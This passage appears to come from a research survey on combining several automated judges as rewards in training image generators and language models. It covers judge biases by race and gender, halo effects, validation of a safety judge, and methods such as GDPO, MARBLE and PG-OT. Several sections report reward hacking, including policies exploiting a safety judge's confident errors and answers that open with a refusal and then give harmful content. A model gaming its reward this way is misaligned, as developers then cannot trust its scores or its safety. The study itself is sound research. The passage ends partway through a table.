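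Safety combines several dimensions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed fairly consistently on visible features, such as whether an answer refuses a request about violence, but much less on criteria that depend on context. Raw agreement can hide such disagreement, because two judges that each flag a random 5% of answers will agree 90.5% of the time even though they measure nothing in common.

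### How quality judges change the people in a picture

Neutrality is harder to test than accuracy, because the test has to vary something the judge is supposed to ignore. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests six image judges this way: PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP, VQAScore (another fidelity judge) and an aesthetics predictor. None of them was designed to score safety or fairness.

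Their first experiments used generators that turn random noise into a picture in a single step. The generator stayed the same, and a program adjusted the starting noise to raise the judge's score:

new noise = old noise + η × gradient of (K + λ × judge's score)

Here η is the step size, K is a term that keeps the noise within its usual range, and λ is the weight on the judge's score. The gradient gives the direction in which the total rises fastest. The program repeated this step 100 times for each picture.

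One set of prompts was for full-body photos of women or men in everyday situations, such as holding a book or riding a bike. A separate classifier rated each picture for sexual content before and after the change. On average, PickScore raised the share of pictures rated above neutral by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The largest rise, with one of the three generators, was 25 points. The classifier could exaggerate the gap if it reacts more strongly to women's bodies, but PickScore also increased bare skin, as a share of the visible person, 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

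Each prompt in the other set included one of 15 occupations but no race or gender, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The team searched for starting noise that made the generator draw, for example, an Asian woman. They then adjusted that noise to raise a judge's score. The table shows how many of the pictures initially classified as non-White were classified as White after the adjustment.

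| Judge | Non-White pictures that became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

For Black subjects, the figure was over 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. White subjects nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the pictures of women into pictures of men.

Some of this could be a return to what the generator usually draws, since the team had to search for noise that produced the less common pictures. They also ran the process to lower the judge's score instead of raising it. Non-White subjects then kept their apparent race more often, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the other pictures became pictures of Black people. This suggests the judges' scores caused much of the shift.

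### What the matched pictures show

To examine the scores directly, Abdel Magid and colleagues used three datasets of matched pictures, which differ mainly in the apparent race or gender of the person. They rescaled each judge's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fitted a regression for each prompt:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

In a simplified version with two racial groups, race is 0 for White and 1 for Black, and gender is 0 for men and 1 for women. Suppose the average scores are 0.3 for White men, 0.1 for Black men, 0.2 for White women and −0.2 for Black women. β₀ is 0.3, β₁ is −0.2 and β₂ is −0.1. These add up to 0, which would be the average for Black women if the effects of race and gender simply added together. Their actual average is −0.2, so β₃ is −0.2. If a judge measured only quality and the pictures were perfectly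 matched, β₁, β₂ and β₃ would all be about zero.

Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps, an average of 27.4 named an occupation. The judges tended to score women higher in jobs that mostly women do in the United States, and men higher in jobs that mostly men do. But they also scored men higher in many jobs where women are the majority, while they did not score women higher in jobs where men are the majority. The gaps were smaller in a dataset whose pictures included uniforms and workplaces.

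HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest whether the prompt was flattering or used a word such as "dishonest". This could explain why raising the two models' scores made so many of the people in generated images White. VQAScore ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions but below them for negative ones.

These measurements are limited because the matched pictures sometimes differed in other ways, such as earrings, facial hair or background. With a significance threshold of 5%, about one test in 20 would also show a difference by chance, so patterns across many prompts are stronger evidence than any single result.

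Race and gender are harder to classify, because a generated person has no identity to report. The team started from photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender. They used CLIP to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, averaged the lists for eight groups (four races and two genders), and assigned each generated picture to the group with the closest average. This method measures resemblance and forces everyone into one of eight groups, and lighting or pose could affect the result. CLIP was also one of the judges under test, and both PickScore and HPS started from CLIP models, so the classifier may share some of their biases. The team tried using skin tone instead, but it depended too much on the lighting. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, although a shift of 89.2% is hard to explain by classification errors alone.

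### Why a small bias matters in a panel

GRPO can amplify even a tiny bias in a judge. Suppose the policy draws eight equally good pictures of a nurse, four of which show a White nurse, and the aesthetics judge adds 0.01 to the score of each of those four. If each of the other judges gives all eight pictures the same score, dividing by the standard deviation gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A bias of 0.1 would give the same advantages.

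A safety judge has no grounds to penalize any of these pictures. A fairness judge that scores the whole set could counteract the bias, but the aesthetics score would then fall as the fairness score rose, and the developer might mistake this for a real trade-off. Any reward designed to improve fairness would first have to offset the quality judge's bias.

The preference data is one likely source of such biases. Xu, Huang and colleagues used their more detailed judge to analyse 10,000 pairs from PickScore's training data. The preferred pictures differed from the rejected ones more on some of the 18 finer dimensions than on others, and an image generator trained on those preferences showed similar biases.

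*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that judges trained on human preferences gave higher scores to more attractive faces, whatever the caption. More specific captions reduced the effect but did not remove it. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because its annotators' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. Some of the difference in scores between faces may reflect picture quality, since the experiment's editing model may handle certain changes better than others.

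General vision-language models have a similar problem. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) asked five of them to rate the technical quality of photographs. Compared with people, they gave too much weight to colourfulness and too little to sharpness, even though colourfulness was unrelated to the human ratings in one of the two datasets. A simple predictor that used the models' internal numbers was less biased in this way than their answers, so the models had better information about quality than their answers used. Adjusting the last stage of the model removed most of the difference.

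*Position* suggests a test for such leaks. The judge scores an ordinary picture and a deliberately unconventional one against two prompts, only one of which asks for the unconventional look. If the judge measures fidelity, its ranking of the pictures should reverse when the prompt changes.

### Halo effects

When one judge scores several dimensions, a good overall impression can raise all the scores together. Psychologists described this halo effect in human raters about a century ago. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), Hu, Gao and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. They altered texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality, and the models often confused one quality with another.

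Halo can remove much of the benefit of a panel because it acts like an error shared by all the judges, so averaging their scores does not cancel it. A policy can then raise all four scores by improving whatever creates the good impression.

Correlated scores don't prove halo, because a good writer may be good at both grammar and argument. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore used a statistical model to account for differences between essays, and measured how strongly each judge's remaining errors correlated across dimensions. Twelve language models graded 977 Portuguese student essays on five skills. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

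Scoring each skill in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test of six cheaper judges, so about half the halo effect remained. Five of the six judges improved. This is good evidence for using separate calls, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also did, although they cost more. OneReward likewise asks a separate question for each dimension, whereas MJ-VIDEO produces all its scores at once.

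Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that the models might show more halo than trained people. But when models and people graded the same English essays on the same traits, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human graders. Sunkavalli considers the question open because the results depended heavily on the method of calculation.

The models also differed in strictness. Their average scores on the Portuguese essays were up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, though all correlated about equally well with the human scores. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. GRPO would remove a constant shift like this from a weighted sum, but a veto with a fixed threshold would reject many more outputs. Grading the same 20 essays before and after an update was enough to reliably detect four of the five version changes.

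A single overall score can also hide a specific weakness. *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (2026) compared people's ratings on six unusual dimensions, such as how pleasant a surface looks to touch, with scores from Q-Align, a general quality judge. Of 81 pictures that people rated poor on the relevant dimension, Q-Align gave 36 a score of at least 4.0. Q-Align produces only one overall score, so this is an example of using a general judge in place of a specialized one, not of a halo effect between separate scores.

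### Validating a safety judge

An audit on fixed examples can find errors that exist before training. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) follows a safety judge from the audit into training to examine what the audit can miss. The judge, Jev, is a commercial model that gives the probability that an answer is harmful. When Jev's confidence is low, a system can pass the answer to a stronger judge, but harmful answers that Jev rates safe with high confidence never get this second check.

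Their procedure has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the wording of the question and the level of confidence that counts as sure. On 100 test answers, Lee and colleagues chose the lowest level at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate, which was 0.93.
2. The developer tests the judge on answers that people have labelled.
3. During training, other judges track how much harm gets through.
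4. People check a sample of the trained policy's answers.

In the second stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers, or 11.2%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one, so all its confident errors were of the kind a policy could exploit. Another safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, missed 15 of the same 30 answers. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, it would have missed about three. Raising the required confidence to 0.99 reduced the misses to 1.9% of harmful answers, but sent 63% of all answers to the stronger judge. When a new version of Jev came out, repeating the tests cost 14 cents and showed almost the same weakness.

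Lee and colleagues then used GRPO to train two language models, of seven and eight billion parameters. They measured the harmful answers that Jev confidently passed both as a share of all harmful answers and as a share of all answers to harmful prompts. These two shares can move in opposite directions. If 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and Jev confidently passes 15 of them, the shares are 15% and 1.5%. If training leaves only 10 harmful answers and Jev confidently passes five, the first share rises to 50% while the second falls to 0.5%.

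This is roughly what happened when the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. The amount fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, while the share usually rose. In the main run, the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54%.

The result changed when Lee and colleagues rounded the reward to 1 for answers that were probably safe and 0 for the rest. Passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Testing Jev on fixed examples could not have predicted the difference, because both rewards used the same judge with the same errors. One likely reason is that the unrounded reward is still higher for an answer with a 1% probability of harm than for one with 20%, while the rounded reward is the same for both. HarmBench, a standard benchmark, would not have revealed the problem either, since the success rate of harmful requests on it still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

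A good safety judge also did not protect other dimensions. With the unrounded reward, the Llama model's answers beat the original model's only 22.7% and 34.1% of the time in a helpfulness test. Adding a helpfulness score on ordinary prompts raised these win rates to 59.4% and 53.2%, and harmful requests succeeded even less often.

The third stage can fail if the judge that tracks harm makes the same errors as the reward judge. When Lee and colleagues trained on a different safety classifier, WildGuard, one tracking judge detected no change in passed harm. Another detected a rise in both runs, which was significant in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers that caused the rise opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content.

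For the final stage, two people labelled 200 answers from the end of two runs with Jev. When Jev had confidently passed an answer and a tracking judge had flagged it, the final human label was "harmful" only 13.3% of the time, so the tracking judges had greatly overstated the remaining harm. The people found 10 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. The second judge used in training caught none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught one. But the two people had not initially agreed that any of the 10 was harmful, which suggests that many were borderline.

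## Training experiments that compare ways of combining rewards

The Jev experiments showed that the same judge can reduce harm or allow more of it, depending on how its scores are used in the reward. Developers have many more ways to use the scores when there is a panel of judges. In most of the experiments below, researchers trained the same model with the same judges and changed only how they combined the scores. The usual baseline is a weighted sum with equal or hand-picked weights.

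### Normalizing each score separately

GRPO normally adds the judges' scores before it calculates the advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) showed that this order loses information. Suppose two judges each give a 0 or a 1, and the policy writes two answers to a prompt. If the first answer fails both judges and the second passes one, the summed rewards are 0 and 1. If the second answer passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the answers advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71 in either case (using n − 1 in the denominator of the standard deviation), so the training signal is no stronger when the second answer passes both judges than when it passes one.

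GDPO normalizes each judge's scores before adding them:

advantage = Σᵢ wᵢ × (scoreᵢ − group meanᵢ) / group standard deviationᵢ

In the first case, only one judge scores the two answers differently, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. In the second case, both judges do, and their contributions add up to −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then rescales the advantages across all the prompts in the batch, which stops the updates from growing as the developer adds judges but still leaves the second case with twice the influence of the first.

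GDPO does not recover all the signal that GRPO loses. In Liu and colleagues' other example, three answers each pass exactly one of two judges, so every sum is 1 and GRPO learns nothing. GDPO also learns nothing here if the judges have equal weights, although Liu and colleagues expect it to produce a signal. An answer that passes one judge fails the other, so its two advantages are equal and opposite, and they cancel.

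The team compared the methods on small language models. One task was calling software tools, scored separately for correct calls and correct format. Another was competition mathematics, scored separately for the right answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows results in percent. AIME is a difficult mathematics exam.

| Test and model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
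|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B: accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B: correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-3B: correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: answers too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B: accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
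| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B: answers too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B: accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B: answers too long | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five training runs, which makes the small gains more credible. On AIME, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but all three models were still less accurate than before training. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons and less accurate in four, and it produced fewer overlong answers in all 15.

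Liu and colleagues also found that adjusting the weights was a poor way to set priorities. Keeping answers short is easier than getting them right, and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length score only to correct answers, a form of hard veto, worked better. With this change, the 7B model trained with GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, higher than before training, with 12.3% of its answers too long. The same model trained with GRPO reached 53.3%, with 29.2% too long. Changing the reward helped GDPO at least as much as switching from GRPO to GDPO had.

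A simpler remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, which also gives the two cases in the first example different advantages. But when the team tried this on tool calls, none of the trained models learned the required format. One possible reason is that correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores only from 0 to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation at least magnifies a format difference when the answers are equally correct.

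Other teams have had mixed results with GDPO. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO beat GRPO on tool calls by 1.3 percentage points with the 1.5B model but lost by 0.7 points with the 3B model. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain in format from 64.4% to 93.8% with the 3B model, but GDPO did no better than a weighted sum when the same model was trained for helpfulness and safety.

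### Merging gradients instead of scores

Normalization puts the judges' scores on the same scale, but improving different scores can still require incompatible changes to the policy. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *MARBLE* by working with each judge's gradient. They trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on five scores: GenEval, text-rendering accuracy, PickScore, HPS and CLIPScore. Many pictures provide useful information about only some of these. A picture of a cat, for example, contains no information about lettering, so combining the scores into a single total obscures the information the picture does provide.

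MARBLE finds a common direction in four steps:

1. The training program calculates a separate advantage, and from it a separate gradient, for each judge.
2. It rescales every gradient to a length of one.
3. It finds the weighted average of the gradients that is as short as possible. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.
4. It rescales this average to the typical length of the original gradients and updates the policy.

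The third step is the minimization:

minimize ‖Σᵢ αᵢgᵢ‖², where αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

Here gᵢ is judge i's rescaled gradient and αᵢ is its weight. The shortest average cannot point away from any judge's gradient, because moving some weight to that judge would then make the average shorter. A small enough step in this direction therefore improves every score on that batch, unless the shortest average is zero. In that case, no direction improves all the scores.

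Suppose two judges' gradients point 120° apart and one is ten times as long as the other. Their sum points nearly the same way as the longer gradient, so the update lowers the other judge's score. MARBLE rescales the gradients and weights them equally, so its update points 60° from each and improves both scores.

In Zhao and colleagues' test, the weighted sum worked against at least one judge in four of the five batches measured, while MARBLE's direction never did. With so few batches, the 95% confidence interval for the weighted sum's 80% rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

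Calculating five gradients at every step cut training speed to 56% of the baseline's. The team therefore recalculated the weights only once every ten steps and smoothed them, keeping 70% of the old value each time. Between recalculations, the program sums the advantages using the latest weights, which requires only one gradient. This version ran at 97% of the baseline's speed and used 14% more memory. However, for nine steps out of ten, MARBLE uses a weighted sum of advantages, and the guarantee of improving every score does not apply.

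The table compares several versions. The original generator's scores are with guidance, a standard technique for making pictures follow the prompt more closely.

| Training | GenEval | Rendered text | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.285 | 0.279 |
| Weighted sum of scores | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
| Rewards in stages, on a hand-made schedule | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.293 | 0.331 |
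| Separate advantages, fixed equal weights | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.272 | 0.346 |
| MARBLE, new weights at every step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.267 | 0.301 |
| MARBLE, new weights every ten steps | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 |

The weighted sum left PickScore and CLIPScore lower than they had been with guidance. MARBLE's standard version improved on the weighted sum in all five scores. Separate advantages with fixed weights account for most of the improvement in PickScore and HPS, while MARBLE's changing weights mattered more for GenEval and rendered text.

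The version that recalculated its weights at every step follows the theory most closely, yet it did little better than the weighted sum. Avoiding conflict between gradients therefore can't fully explain MARBLE's success. Zhao and colleagues attribute that version's weak result to weights that fluctuate from batch to batch. The amount of smoothing also mattered, as rendered-text accuracy fell to 0.80 when the program kept only 10% of the old weights. MARBLE removes the need to choose reward weights but adds other settings to tune.

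Twenty people rated 30 pictures from each of three methods on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which method produced them. For fidelity, MARBLE averaged 4.63, training in stages 4.26 and the weighted sum 3.60. For image quality, the averages were 4.41, 3.58 and 2.79. The sample of pictures was small, but these ratings do not depend on the judges used in training.

### Learning from the best compromises

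Other methods for image generators compare outputs on all their scores and learn from the Pareto-optimal ones. In *Parrot*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2024) selected these outputs within each batch. They also trained a second network to expand the user's prompt.

In 2025, a partly overlapping team, Lee, Li and colleagues, presented CaPO in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*. For each prompt, they generated 16 pictures and converted each judge's scores to a common scale, the estimated probability of beating the other 15. They then paired Pareto-optimal pictures with pictures from the bottom of the range and trained the generator to prefer the former. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion XL with three judges, using the same judges for training and for scoring the results. Pictures from the trained model beat the original model's 79.2% of the time on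 aesthetics and 54.6% on fidelity. When the team chose the pairs by the sum of the scores instead, the figures were 75.0% and 52.5%. On general preference, both methods won 61.2% of the time.

Ba and colleagues went further with Pareto-guided optimal transport (PG-OT), which sets targets for each prompt. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo and started with two judges of fidelity, CLIP and ICT, and two of human preference, HPS and HP. Training has four parts:

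1. Before training, the generator draws 50 pictures for each prompt. The judges score them, and the Pareto-optimal combinations of scores become the targets.
2. During training, the program moves the scores of worse pictures towards these targets.
3. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o looks for visual damage typical of each judge. If it finds any, the program drops the judge responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.
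4. Once the remaining judges are stable, better pictures from the current generator replace the fixed targets.

Optimal transport matches the points in one set to those in another so as to minimize a total over the pairs. Here the total is the sum of the squared distances between each picture's scores and its target. Suppose the targets for a prompt are (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), and the generator produces pictures that score (0.45, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.45). The squared distance per picture is 0.21 if each picture is matched to the nearer target and 0.36 if the targets are swapped. Training therefore moves the first picture's scores towards the first target and the second picture's towards the second, which preserves both compromises.

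Separate targets make sense because the highest score a good picture can reach differs between prompts. Ba and colleagues argue that a single target for all prompts pushes some pictures beyond that score and causes reward hacking. But in the usual formula the target is a constant, so changing it doesn't change the gradient. More importantly, a weighted sum keeps rewarding higher scores indefinitely, whereas PG-OT pushes a picture less as it approaches its target.

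### Which judges PG-OT dropped

Ba and colleagues divided the judges into strong and weak by how often they predicted people's choices between pictures. HP was right 88.5% of the time, ICT 87.6%, HPS 72.9% and CLIP 60.3%. The team had earlier introduced HP, ICT and one of the two datasets used in this test, so the test may have favoured those two judges.

At step 200, GPT-4o detected oversaturated colours and vertical stripes that it linked to HPS, so the program dropped that judge. At step 600, the program dropped CLIP after pictures became blurred and pixelated. At step 800, with only ICT and HP left, it switched to using the generator's own pictures as targets. In a separate check on 200 examples, GPT-4o's assessments matched those of human experts 90.5% of the time.

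The team also tried to detect the damage from the scores alone. A measure of how far the scores had moved from the original distribution jumped for all four judges at step 200, so it could not identify the one responsible. Experts blamed HPS for the damage, but the average HPS score on the tracked prompt fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500, so a monitor that checked for a rise in HPS would have missed this case.

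### How well PG-OT worked

Averages can hide losses, as in the earlier CLIP-only run, where CLIP rose by 7.3% while HP fell by 4.4%. Ba and colleagues therefore report a joint domination rate, the share of pictures that every judge scores higher than the original generator's picture, and a joint collapse rate, the share that every judge scores lower. If two judges' verdicts were independent coin tosses, the joint domination rate would be 25%. The table gives percentages, and the ranges cover four sets of weights.

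| Training | Better on ICT | Better on HP | Better on both | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 49.0 | 47.1 | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| HP alone | 52.5 | 90.3 | 36.2 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Weighted sums of four judges | 50.4–52.0 | 52.1–57.2 | 26.2–29.5 | 12.4–13.4 | 2.6–3.7 |
| PG-OT | 56.4 | 85.2 | 48.0 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

PG-OT did best on all three joint measures. These measures favour it somewhat, because ICT and HP are the two judges it trained on to the end. On CLIP, it beat the original generator only 43.6% of the time. But three judges not used in training (PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetics predictor) gave PG-OT higher average scores than the original generator or one trained on HP alone.

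The joint rate for HP alone is inconsistent with the win rates in the same row. If 90.3% of pictures improved on HP and 52.5% improved on ICT, at least about 42.7% improved on both, because at most 9.7% did not improve on HP. A joint rate of 36.2% is impossible unless the figures come from different pictures. If the win rates are right, PG-OT's lead over HP alone is at most 5.3 points, not 11.8.

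The comparison with weighted sums is also uneven, because PG-OT dropped two weak judges and kept only ICT and HP, while the weighted sums used all four. Ba and colleagues do not report a weighted sum of only ICT and HP, which would be the obvious control. Their closest result comes from merging two generators, one trained on ICT and the other on HP, which reached a joint rate of 26.1%. This suggests that dropping the weak judges would not have been enough by itself, but merging trained generators differs from training one generator on both scores.

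Ten people also compared pictures for fidelity and visual appeal. They preferred PG-OT to the original generator 76.3% of the time, to a weighted sum of four judges 79.6% of the time and to HP alone 61.3% of the time. The study used 300 prompts, but each reported percentage is consistent with 93 comparisons. With 93 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the result against HP alone would be about 51% to 71%, which makes that advantage much less certain than the one over the weighted sum.

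### Changing the weights during training

Another option, which takes less compute, is to keep the weighted sum but adjust its weights as the policy learns. He et al. noticed that a policy often masters one dimension before another. In one of their tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, when the policy had only begun to learn the format. Once nearly all the answers are equally correct, the remaining differences in their correctness scores may be mostly noise.

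Their method, SAW, gives more weight to judges whose scores still vary a lot relative to their average:

weight of judge i = (spreadᵢ / averageᵢ) / Σⱼ (spreadⱼ / averageⱼ)

Suppose the correctness scores in a batch average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the format scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The ratios of standard deviation to average are 0.1 and 0.4, so correctness gets a weight of 0.2 and format gets 0.8. The program can apply these weights to the raw scores in GRPO or to the separate advantages in GDPO.

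A judge with widely spread scores already has a large effective weight in GRPO. GDPO removes that advantage, whereas SAW usually increases it. Both methods improved on ordinary GRPO, which suggests that no single way of treating a judge's spread is always correct. The right treatment depends on whether the spread reflects real differences between outputs.

Adding SAW produced small gains in tool-call accuracy. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 32.55% to 33.53% for the 1.5B model and from 36.27% to 36.35% for the 3B model. With GDPO, it rose from 33.82% to 34.02% and from 35.58% to 36.62%, respectively. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each model, which does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

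They also trained the 1.5B model to summarize Reddit posts, with a Gemini model scoring quality and conciseness. SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same Gemini model scored the summaries in training and in the test, so some of the gain may be specific to its scoring.

SAW is attractive mainly because it needs only averages and standard deviations, and computing them added less than 3% to training time. Another method, which calculates weights from gradients, more than doubled training time and usually did slightly worse.

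SAW could be risky for safety. If 99% of outputs pass a safety check that scores 1 or 0, the average score is 0.99 and the standard deviation is about 0.1. The ratio of standard deviation to average is then only about 0.1, so SAW would give safety a low weight, however serious the rare failures are. Developers can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but they would have to choose these themselves. He and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time, and neither task included a safety score.

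### Training separate policies and merging them

Liang and colleagues avoid combining the rewards before the update. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns to produce answers that fail on any of them. When the model writes an answer, each policy scores every possible next token. PRISM combines the scores like this:

combined score = Σᵢ αᵢ × (score from policy i) − γ × (score from the negative policy)

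The sum of the weights αᵢ, minus γ, must equal one. In one test with three rewards, the largest weight was 0.55, the other two were 0.25 each, and γ was 0.05. Developers can change the weights after training, so a single run provides many trade-offs. For example, giving the format policy the largest weight produced the most answers in the correct format.

The policies are only partly separate because they share one language model. A short set of learned numbers at the start of the input determines which policy the model follows. The updates for each reward also change the shared model, so they can still conflict there. Generating text takes more compute. With three rewards, the model has to process every token four times, although it can do so in parallel.

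PRISM was somewhat more accurate than the alternatives on tool calls with Qwen2.5-3B under the benchmark's own scoring, at 53.5% compared with 52.1% for GDPO and 51.3% for a weighted sum. Under the stricter scoring used for the training reward, PRISM and GDPO were almost level at 36.2% and 36.4%. Using one positive policy for all the rewards reduced PRISM's two scores to 52.6% and 34.4%, so using separate policies added one or two points.

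The largest gain came on difficult science questions with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. With PRISM, 28.4% of answers were both correct and in the required format, against 9.6% with the best alternative. Most of the difference came from format, which was right in 81.3% of answers against 27.7%, while accuracy alone was 33.0% against 30.8%.

Liang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B for helpfulness and safety. On one of their three test sets, PRISM scored 3.17 for usefulness and 3.65 for harmlessness, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for a weighted sum. PRISM also scored higher on both qualities in the other two sets, but by smaller margins. This is the only safety comparison among these experiments, and none of them used a fairness score in training.

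### Why the methods cannot be ranked

Every new method beat a plain weighted sum on most of the measures its developers chose. GDPO, MARBLE and PRISM all calculate a separate advantage for each judge. MARBLE's test with fixed weights suggests that this change accounts for much of the gain in PickScore and HPS.

It is much harder to say which method is best, because no experiment compared MARBLE with PG-OT, and the two were used to train different generators on different judges. Zhao and colleagues did not report a joint domination rate, and their average scores cannot be converted into one. PG-OT also follows the judges' gradients through the finished picture, so it cannot use a judge that is a program returning only a number.

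Even experiments on the same task may not be comparable. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 31.9% on a tool-calling benchmark in the GDPO experiments and 49.3% on the same version of the benchmark in the PRISM experiments. That gap is larger than any difference in overall accuracy between GRPO, GDPO and PRISM on the benchmark, so it's safe to compare methods only within one team's experiment.

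The weighted-sum baselines may also have been too weak, since most used equal weights or a handful of alternatives. They might do better if developers put as much effort into the weights as Zhao and colleagues put into smoothing, though Zhao and colleagues' weighted sum still did poorly after the weights on GenEval and rendered text were doubled.

### Whether the extra judges helped

In CaPO's experiments, training a generator on three judges instead of one lowered its win rate only on aesthetics. The Stable Diffusion XL generator that Lee and colleagues trained on all three judges won 61.2% of comparisons on general preference and 54.6% on fidelity, while generators trained only on the relevant judge won 61.1% and 53.2%. On aesthetics, the three-judge generator won 79.2% and the single-judge generator won 83.1%.

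Liu and colleagues more directly tested the effect of adding a judge. They trained a coding model to pass tests and keep its answers short, then repeated the run with an added score for code that runs without errors. The added score reduced the share of faulty programs on all four benchmarks, both with GDPO and with GRPO. With GDPO, the share fell from 13.2% to 2.5% on one benchmark, but the pass rate fell slightly on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. With GRPO, the pass rate rose on three.

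Liang and colleagues found something similar when they increased the number of rewards from one to three in training on tool calls. Correctness fell clearly with GDPO and with a product of the scores, but hardly changed with PRISM. It also stayed fairly stable with a weighted sum, but that method improved format and length much less.

PG-OT provides the clearest evidence that combining judges can do harm. Training on HP alone gave a higher joint domination rate than any weighted sum of four judges, even when the rate counted all four. In a version of PG-OT with fixed targets and all four judges, 7.4% of pictures improved on every judge. Letting GPT-4o remove weak judges during training raised this to 14.9%, even though the measure still included the removed judges. *Strong Reward Only*, a companion paper, concludes that multi-reward training does not inherently prevent reward hacking and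 works only as well as its judges.

CLIP also did poorly in MARBLE's human study, where CLIPScore had no correlation with people's ratings of image quality and a correlation of only 0.09 with their ratings of fidelity. HPS, which PG-OT removed first, had the highest correlations of the six scores tested, at 0.66 for quality and 0.56 for fidelity. A judge that is reliable for one generator and training method can therefore cause damage with another.

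The added judges that helped most checked something definite that the existing scores had missed, as the score for faulty code and the unit tests that prevented CGPO's coding collapse did. CLIP and HPS instead added more scores for fidelity and appeal, which ICT and HP already covered.

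## Training experiments with a fairness reward

Unlike aesthetics, fairness depends on the mix of people across many pictures, so a fairness judge has to compare a whole group with a target and turn the result into a separate reward for each picture. Giving every picture the group's overall score would not work, because all the GRPO advantages would be zero.

### How eight pictures share the credit

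Suppose the prompt is "a doctor at work", the policy draws seven men and one woman, and the target is equal shares. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, use this reward for an attribute with two categories:

reward = log(pictures in the other category / pictures in this picture's category)

Each picture of a man receives log(1/7), or −1.95, and the picture of the woman receives log(7/1), or +1.95. With four men and four women, every reward would be zero. The full method also limits rewards to between −5 and +5, and adjusts them for attributes with more than two categories so that they are still zero when the shares are equal.

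The reward can't help if a category is missing from the group. A policy that draws a woman one time in eight will produce no women in 34% of groups of eight, and GRPO's usual formula gets no signal from those groups. With groups of 20, the size Chen and colleagues used, only 7% will have no women.

The woman's picture also earns its high reward even if it is badly drawn, so the developer needs other judges too. These may pull the other way, since quality judges can favour some groups, as Abdel Magid and colleagues found for images and *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) for video. Suppose an aesthetics judge gives every man 0.8 and the woman 0.6:

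| | Each man | The woman |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness reward | −1.95 | +1.95 |
| Fairness advantage | −0.38 | +2.65 |
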